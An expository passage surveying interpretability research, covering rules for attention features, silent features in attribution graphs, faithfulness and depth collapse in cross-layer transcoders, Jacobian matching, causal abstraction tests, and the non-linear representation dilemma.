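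### Written rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned feature pairs into explicit rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and tried to state when each of the resulting features is active. They describe three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Condition for the output feature | Example |
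|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | one feature occurs earlier and another is active now | "If" … "then" |
| Absence | a skip-gram occurs without a certain distractor | "://" … "com", but no "twitter" |
| Counting | a feature occurs often enough, or more often than another | repeated uses of "games" |

The absence rule follows from competition for attention. The output feature in this example normally activates at the end of a web address, because "com" attends to "://", which promotes the feature. If "twitter" is present, "com" attends to it more strongly than to "://". Since "twitter" slightly suppresses the feature and draws attention away from "://", the feature weakens.

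With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier features that most promoted the output feature and, for each of these, the 100 current features that attended to it most. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect on the output feature. The final description predicts that the output feature is active if any of the selected pairs occurs.

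About 100 skip-gram rules described most of the features well, though accuracy was generally lower in higher layers. Some features need far fewer rules, and the pair "If" and "then" explains most of one feature's behaviour. A person can read a list of 100 rules line by line, but the list resembles the bag of heuristics for arithmetic more than a short general rule.

The accuracy figures probably also overstate how well the rules work. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on texts that activated a feature most strongly and on random texts where it was inactive. Random texts rarely resemble the activating ones, so this test seldom catches a rule that is too broad. The test also scores each feature as on or off, which ignores how active it is. The rules predict a feature in one attention head's output, so a complete rule for the model's behaviour would still have to connect that feature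 to what the model writes.

Absence rules are common. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had a possible distractor, and the share grew in higher layers. To test the effect of distractors, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of suitable texts, and the feature's average activation fell with each copy. Someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature most would probably miss such a rule, because the feature's activation is low in texts that contain the distractor.

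### Causes that work by silence

The same difficulty arises in attribution graphs, which show only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found an example while studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up answers. When asked, as an assistant, which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "Pickleball".

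The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any conversation with the assistant promote this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names promote it further. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

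Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the default features and −4 from the features for Jordan as a known person. Its total input is −1, so its activation is zero. The graph therefore has no node for it and no edge for the −4 that kept it inactive. The known-person features may have made the answer possible, but the graph doesn't show this effect. The remaining path from Jordan to basketball suggests the rule "name the person's sport" without the condition that the model must recognise the person.

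Comparing two prompts can reveal inactive features that the graph leaves out. The researchers looked for features that were active on the question about Batkin, the question about Jordan, or both. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin but weaker or inactive for Jordan. Once researchers know which inactive features matter, they can add them to the graph and calculate their inputs, including the negative ones. In the Jordan graph, this showed that features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features.

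Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-person and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But the circuit is probably incomplete, because activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations.

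The circuit still helps explain a real error. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them substantially made the model decline. The rule "answer if you know the answer, otherwise decline" doesn't predict this mistake. A rule based on whether the model recognises the name predicts it better, although the circuit doesn't show how strong the recognition must be.

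Comparing two prompts reveals a silent feature only if its activity differs between them, so researchers need some idea of the condition before they choose the pair. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search: ablate active features one at a time and record which silent features become active. This would find the "can't answer" feature in the example above, since removing the −4 leaves an input of +3. But if two known-person features each contributed −4, removing either one would leave an input of −1, and the search would miss the "can't answer" feature.

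## Faithfulness: whether the substitute computes as the model does

Even a graph that included attention and inactive features would describe the replacement model, not the original, which may reach the same outputs by different steps. A rule read from the graph could therefore be true of the transcoders without being true of the language model.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model computes its outputs by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects in later layers. Two easier measures can give good results even when the steps differ. The match rate compares only the models' final outputs. Reconstruction error compares each MLP's output with its substitute's, but only on the inputs tested and only when neither model has been altered. Ameisen and colleagues point out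 that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function, which would show up as large errors on unusual text.

The easier measures don't always agree with each other, either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built a substitute from a model's own neurons by keeping the most active ones in each layer and applying a trained linear correction. This substitute reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the next-token probabilities closer to the original model's. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match those probabilities.

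### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether their graphs predict the effects of ablation in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, recorded how much the activations of later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.72. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features strongly affect which others. However, the test used only the size of each effect, so it doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predict if an activation rises or falls.

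A second test compared the local replacement model with the original more broadly. The researchers perturbed both models at one token position and measured how far the activations in each later layer moved from their unperturbed values. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two changes of equal size with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared size.

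The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the change becomes gradually less accurate, and its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size goes wrong because the local replacement model doesn't recompute layer normalisation. These growing errors are a problem for anyone reading a rule from a graph, because a rule connects the prompt to the output across the whole depth of the model. The graph is more reliable for single steps between nearby layers.

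Larger CLTs matched the original model's outputs more often, but they were slightly less faithful in this test. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs, so the test gives no reason to prefer either kind. However, an average over many perturbations could hide a step that one of them leaves out.

### A computation that loses its second step

Ameisen and colleagues found that the CLT graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" may be missing a step. In the graph made with per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT collapses the chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1, and its graph doesn't show this exchange. Such collapsing is partly why paths are shorter in CLT graphs. Merging repeated copies of one feature makes a graph easier to read and may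 do no harm. But if the original model also passes information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features, the CLT graph leaves out part of the computation.

Nobody knows the true steps in that case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) therefore uses a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

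$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Neuron $e$ is active only when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ only in the opposite case, so $e + f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only when both XORs are true:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

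| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with enough pressure towards sparsity, reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features produced these outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that don't apply.

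Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps. The second-layer transcoder read only the four intermediate values and, like the real neuron, was active only when both XORs were true.

The researchers could expose the difference by erasing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ after the first layer writes them and before the second layer reads them. In the original network, $i$ would then become ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 on every input, so the answer would always be false. In the CLT, first-layer features write $i$ directly from the inputs, so the erasure doesn't affect it. On the first input in the table, the original's answer changes from true to false, while the CLT's stays true.

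Ameisen and colleagues hoped that making a CLT reproduce every layer's output, not only the final one, would keep its mechanism close to the original model's. In this network, the CLT reproduced every intermediate value exactly but used a different mechanism.

### Why training favours the shortcut

When a CLT feature is already active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. Using a separate feature for each layer gives a total length of $N$. For nine layers, the lengths are 3 and 9. A TopK rule counts only active features, so the extra decoder vectors add no penalty at all. Training therefore encourages a CLT to move computation into features that read the early layers, an effect called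 depth collapse.

A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, but the penalty applies only to active features. A lookup table with thousands of entries therefore incurs little penalty if only a few of them are active on any input, so training can favor it over the true steps. The size of the dictionary limits such tables, but the toy network hardly tests that limit, since it has only 16 inputs. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for a language model, in which case its CLT would have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

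They suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of 9 instead of 3. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. They had not systematically tested either remedy. Someone who tried separate penalties in CLTs for Qwen-3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. If that result holds up, the way the penalty measures length is probably not the main cause of the imbalance.

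### Signs of depth collapse in language models

The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with matching settings, including a loss summed over all layers. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the activations that both had to reproduce can't fully explain the imbalance.

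They also made graphs of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on several dozen prompts and calculated how much of the positive contribution to the top output came from each layer's features. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew roughly evenly with depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled, because the CLT and the transcoders came from different projects. A CLT that correctly merged copies of the same feature would also shift the contribution towards early layers, so we can't tell from this result whether the CLT merged copies or skipped a step.

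The pattern varies between CLTs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. It activates 360 features per token and can distribute them freely across layers, so an equal split would give each layer 10. The middle layers received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and the last layer received only 0.9. Most of this reflects how hard each layer is to reconstruct, since the middle layers were the hardest when every layer had 10 features. The first layers were easy to reconstruct but still received more than an equal share, including 13.8 in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this surplus to the same cause, that early features can write to every later layer with little penalty. Their selection method may add to the surplus, because it ranks features partly by the length of their concatenated decoder vectors.

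In this CLT, features from earlier layers reconstruct much of what the last layers write. A graph based on it would therefore attribute computation done in the last layers to earlier features.

### Two explanations of a licence text

Depth collapse can change the rule a researcher reads from a graph. The MIT licence, a short text attached to many open-source programs, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The researchers traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

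In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together produce the answer. One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". It receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and some directly from the words of this licence. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that tense. The researchers interpret the graph as showing general grammar with a small memorised correction.

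The CLT graph also contains a feature for saying "sell", but it gets most of its input from features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active on nearly all text. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for lists of verbs. On this account, the model has memorised the sentence and uses no general grammar to complete it.

These accounts lead to different predictions about a licence that is new to the model. If the present-tense features are part of the mechanism, they should also affect the model's predictions in a new list of verbs. The researchers invented a licence with such a list, and the features were active on it. Suppressing them shifted the model's predictions from the present tense to words such as "publishing" and "licensing". On the real licence, the same intervention changed "sell" to "selling". The features were also active on 11 of 20 other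 texts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control texts.

This is good evidence that Gemma 2 has a general mechanism for the tense of verbs in a list, and that the CLT graph misses it. It is weaker evidence about how much the mechanism normally contributes to "sell" in the real licence, where the model may also have memorised the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right about this text and the per-layer transcoders wrong. Lange, one of the researchers, also says that their CLTs fail on memorised text for reasons they can't yet explain, so the missing features could be part of that wider failure rather than a result of depth collapse.

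### Whether a different mechanism matters

A reader of the work objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data, and suggested giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1.

We can see what might happen with a lookup table written by hand. Let one entry be ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which is 1 on the first input in the table above and 0 on the other 15. Write similar entries for the other three combinations with a true answer, and add up all four. This sum agrees with the original network's $i$ on all 16 inputs. Now set $a = 2$, $b = −1$ and $c = d = 1$. In the original network, $e$ is 2 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so $i$ is 1. All four entries of the lookup table are 0. The two networks agree on every input they were designed for and disagree on this one. (The trained CLT's weights differ from these,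 so its answer could be different.)

Lange called the suggestion interesting but did not accept that faithfulness is the same as making correct predictions on new inputs. Two models might multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. They would give the same answers to every new problem but have different circuits, so faithfulness is a stronger claim than agreement on outputs.

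The appropriate standard depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants only a behavioural rule can accept any mechanism that predicts the outputs correctly across the domain, including on unusual inputs. Finding out whether the model works through intermediate steps or recalls a memorised answer requires the correct mechanism, as does editing one of those steps.

### Unfaithfulness within a single layer

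Per-layer transcoders kept both steps in the XOR network. Each one replaces a single layer and has to reproduce that layer's output, so it has fewer ways to diverge from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that per-layer transcoders can still be unfaithful, though Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

The layer in his example takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It handles each number separately with two neurons:

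$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and writes all three 1s at once. It also rotated its ordinary features for the first three numbers so that they were inactive on $p$. The transcoder had memorised $p$, whereas the layer treats it like any other input.

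This happens because of the sparsity penalty: on $p$, the correct solution activates three features, while the memorised one activates only one. In Olah's experiments, memorised features appeared when the repetition and the sparsity pressure were together strong enough. Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences, so transcoders for language models could be affected too.

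The memorised feature gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to a small change in the input. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. On $p$, it correctly writes 1 to each. If we lower x₁ from 1 to 0.9, the correct outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature writes 0.9 to all three.

A matrix called the Jacobian records these responses. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

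$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the layer's and the transcoder's Jacobians to the training loss. Computing the full matrices for a real MLP would be very expensive. Instead, one can multiply both by random vectors $v$ and penalise

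$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert^2$$

which has the same average up to a constant factor. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature, though some of the ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could get around the usual sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative offsets. Such features would be barely active, so they would incur little penalty, but they would strongly affect the Jacobian. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps prevent this. He also argues that a perfect Jacobian match would be undesirable. If a real feature is spread over ten neurons in superposition, its activity should appear in the Jacobian as one large component and nine small ones. The small components belong to other things that the same neurons help represent, and a good transcoder should ignore them.

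### Features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the Jacobian test to language models, using per-layer transcoders trained by other researchers. It first separates out neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In one transcoder, two-thirds of the way through the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, these features make up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of feature activations. They are much rarer in the early layers.

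In the same layer, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The transcoder therefore matched the layer's response to small changes almost entirely through features that copy neurons already in the model.

The other features also depend more on the transcoder's random starting weights, and a feature that disappears after retraining is a poor basis for a rule about the model. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on this layer that differed only in those weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of these were neuron features.

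Arithmetic also depended mostly on neuron features. Ablating the contributions of the features that match the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoders find patterns that single neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the pair, then checked the text on which each was most active. That text contained the pair 76% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such pairs as separate units or whether the transcoder has only found a regularity in the text.

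Olah's argument about superposition means that even an ideal transcoder would score below 1 on the Jacobian test. The argument is a weaker defence of the features that don't match neurons, because a real feature spread over several neurons should still appear as a large component. But the test covers only small changes, and the researchers did not measure faithfulness under the larger interventions used in circuit research, so the 0.05 doesn't prove that these features have no counterpart in the model.

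They also examined two open CLTs and found that the more a feature relied on its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, CLTs are meant to find features that combine neurons from several layers, and a correct feature of this kind would also not closely resemble any single neuron. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by blocking an earlier layer's output from reaching a later layer in the original model, as in the XOR network. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature. It should break if the later layer needs the earlier one's result, in which case a CLT feature that spans both layers has skipped a step.

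## When a network counts as implementing a rule

Suppose a circuit describes a model's computation faithfully, and a rule fits the model's outputs across a whole domain. To say that the model implements the rule, we still have to show that its internal steps match the rule's.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the formal theory of causal abstraction into a method for testing whether a network implements a rule. They write the rule as an algorithm with named intermediate variables and match each variable to a part of the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output.

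### Swapping a partial sum

One example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, and that a certain group of neurons, L, holds a + b. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the activations at L with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which we use the hypothesized algorithm to predict the exact output.

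One swap is not enough to show that L holds a + b, because if L held b + c instead, the output would be 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. Taking the saved activations from (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the output would still be 12 if L held a + b but 13 if it held b + c. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, which here means a million pairs.

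Even if every swap gives the predicted output, L might hold a and b separately, and later layers might add all three numbers at once. The formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lets a researcher ignore parts of the network, treat several neurons as one variable, and treat several activation patterns as one value. The patterns for "4 and 5" and "3 and 6" can therefore both count as the value 9, so the network can satisfy the definition without adding a and b at L. To find out whether it adds them there, we would have to check whether L's activations look the same for both pairs.

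Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps on which network and algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{v \leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big]$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on $x$ when $L$ has the activations it would have on $x'$, and $A_{v \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's output on $x$ when the variable $v$ has its value from $x'$. Fidelity is the same kind of measure without the swap.

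Geiger and colleagues applied the method to pairs of sentences with complicated combinations of "every", "some", "no" and "not". A logical procedure can determine whether one sentence follows from the other by comparing them phrase by phrase. A classifier based on the language model BERT classified 88% of the hardest test pairs correctly, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed this procedure. An older type of network, an LSTM, got 46% right and showed no sign of following it. Lindsey and colleagues ran a looser test of the same kind when they replaced "Texas" features with "California" features. It was looser because they chose how strongly to activate the new features.

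### One rule, several mechanisms

Networks trained on modular addition show why the swaps are needed. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The behavioural rule is one line long and covers every input.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that small transformers add numbers modulo $p$ by adding angles on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed the same method for ordinary addition in language models. Each number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network uses several circles with different values of $k$. Ablating the corresponding wave patterns confirmed this account. The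 networks first memorised their training examples and only later came to rely on the circles, so one network can get the same training examples right by different means at different times.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two similar one-layer transformers with $p = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. The network with ordinary attention used the clock, which adds angles using multiplication that attention can do. Attention can't do this multiplication when its weights are constant, and the other network used an algorithm they call the pizza.

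The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour dial with 12 at 0°, the numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Every pair that sums to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, either at 15° or on the opposite side at 195°. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The score for an answer becomes

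$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score of the correct answer depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 195° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | none (at the centre) | 1 | 0 |

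When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, as 7 and 1 are, their midpoint gives no information about the sum. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for certain differences between the numbers. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. With one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

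Both networks follow the rule "add and take the remainder", but their scores differ, so a more detailed record of behaviour can rule out some mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm, and sharp switches between the two as they varied the network's width and attention strength.

Other researchers have looked for one description that covers the variants. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the circle algorithm to other operations, such as combining permutations, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for modular addition, though it notes that earlier work found many more frequencies in one-layer MLPs than in one-layer transformers.

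Whether two networks count as implementing the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. The clock and pizza networks both represent the remainder of a + b before they produce an answer, so both would probably pass an interchange test for an algorithm with that remainder as its only intermediate variable. An algorithm that also specifies how to compute the remainder from a and b would fit only one of them.

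### One network, several algorithms

The interchange test would at least settle which rule a network implements if only one algorithm passed it for that network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR perfectly.

More than one algorithm can compute XOR. One computes it as "a or b, but not both", and another as "a without b, or b without a". They always give the same answer but take different steps. When both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's intermediate values, "a or b" and "both", are 1, whereas the second's, "a without b" and "b without a", are 0.

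Méloux and colleagues started with a network that computed XOR. They tested every combination of its neurons and connections with the rest removed, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Next, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

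One circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we set the cutoff at 1.5, it computes AND. Each choice affects how we can interpret the neurons in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring every variable to have only two values. A variable that counted how many inputs are 1 would describe the neuron without a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues use logic gates because these can express any computation, but that choice may be a large part of why they count so many interpretations.

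As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks with the same weights, so they may have fewer alternative interpretations than these networks do.

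There is little direct evidence about large models because nobody can list all their circuits. The closest case in the study is a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### When the map does the computing

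So far each variable has matched a group of neurons. Because most neurons are polysemantic, researchers usually convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses a linear map that in effect rotates the activation space. It trains the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's outputs after the corresponding swap.

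The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
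3. In every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output on every input.

The swaps in the theorem use only values that some input, or some earlier swap, can produce. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove, for instance, that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

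The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why the theorem holds. Because different inputs produce different activations, the activations at any layer identify the whole input, such as (1, 2, 3). A complicated enough map can look up this input, write a + b = 3 in one coordinate, and store everything else in the others. If a swap changes that coordinate to 9, the map can compute the new answer, 9 + 3 = 12, and convert the coordinates back into activations that make the remaining layers output 12. The swap succeeds however the network adds, because the map has done the addition.

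A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train reversible neural networks to serve as such maps. One task was to decide whether two equality tests, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, have the same result. In a trained network, the IIA of an algorithm that computes the two tests separately fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps even gave an IIA above 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

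They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. At every model size, non-linear maps perfectly aligned this algorithm with models that had random weights and could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The theorem does not cover the results for models that could not do the task, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

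Training did not always find an accurate map. For the equality task, one proposed algorithm copies $x_1$ and leaves all the comparisons to a later step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one exists. The non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but could not fit 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for the function that the proof describes. The practical danger therefore depends on how powerful a map researchers use and how much data they train it on.

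### What it costs to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues tested linear ones in networks whose algorithm they knew. They used a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a network until swaps inside it have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. If P, Q and R are three equality tests, the formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always agree but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow each formula and tested both formulas on both networks:

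| Formula the network learned | IIA of that formula, linear map | IIA of the other formula, linear map |
|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| Q and (P or R) | about 1 | about 0.65 |

From the second layer on, linear maps identified the right formula both times, while non-linear maps scored the two formulas almost equally well. But training had placed each variable in its own fixed group of neurons, the arrangement a simple map finds most easily. A network trained in the ordinary way might encode its variables non-linearly, and a linear map would then miss them. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps when there is reason to think the variables are linearly encoded, but say they can't formally justify this. In the name task, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

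Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. The 159 matches in the XOR network used groups of neurons with no rotation. Circuits made of transcoder features also rely on fairly simple maps, since a variable such as "the state is Texas" corresponds to a group of features. But researchers choose the group by hand for each prompt, and the linearity of the features does not remove that freedom.

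We could also prefer the shortest account. This counts against elaborate maps if we measure the length of both the map and the algorithm, because a map that does the addition itself has to contain the instructions for adding. But we would still have to decide how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers faced the same question about probes, classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. The shortest account can also be wrong. The clock formula is shorter than the pizza formula and gives the same answers when there are no ties, but it describes the constant-attention network less well.

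Requiring the map to work on new inputs is more promising. In the main name experiments, the test sentences were new but their names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the 410-million-parameter model when its weights were random. With the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. Apparently the random model's map had depended on particular names, while the trained model's map relied on something that applied to names in general.

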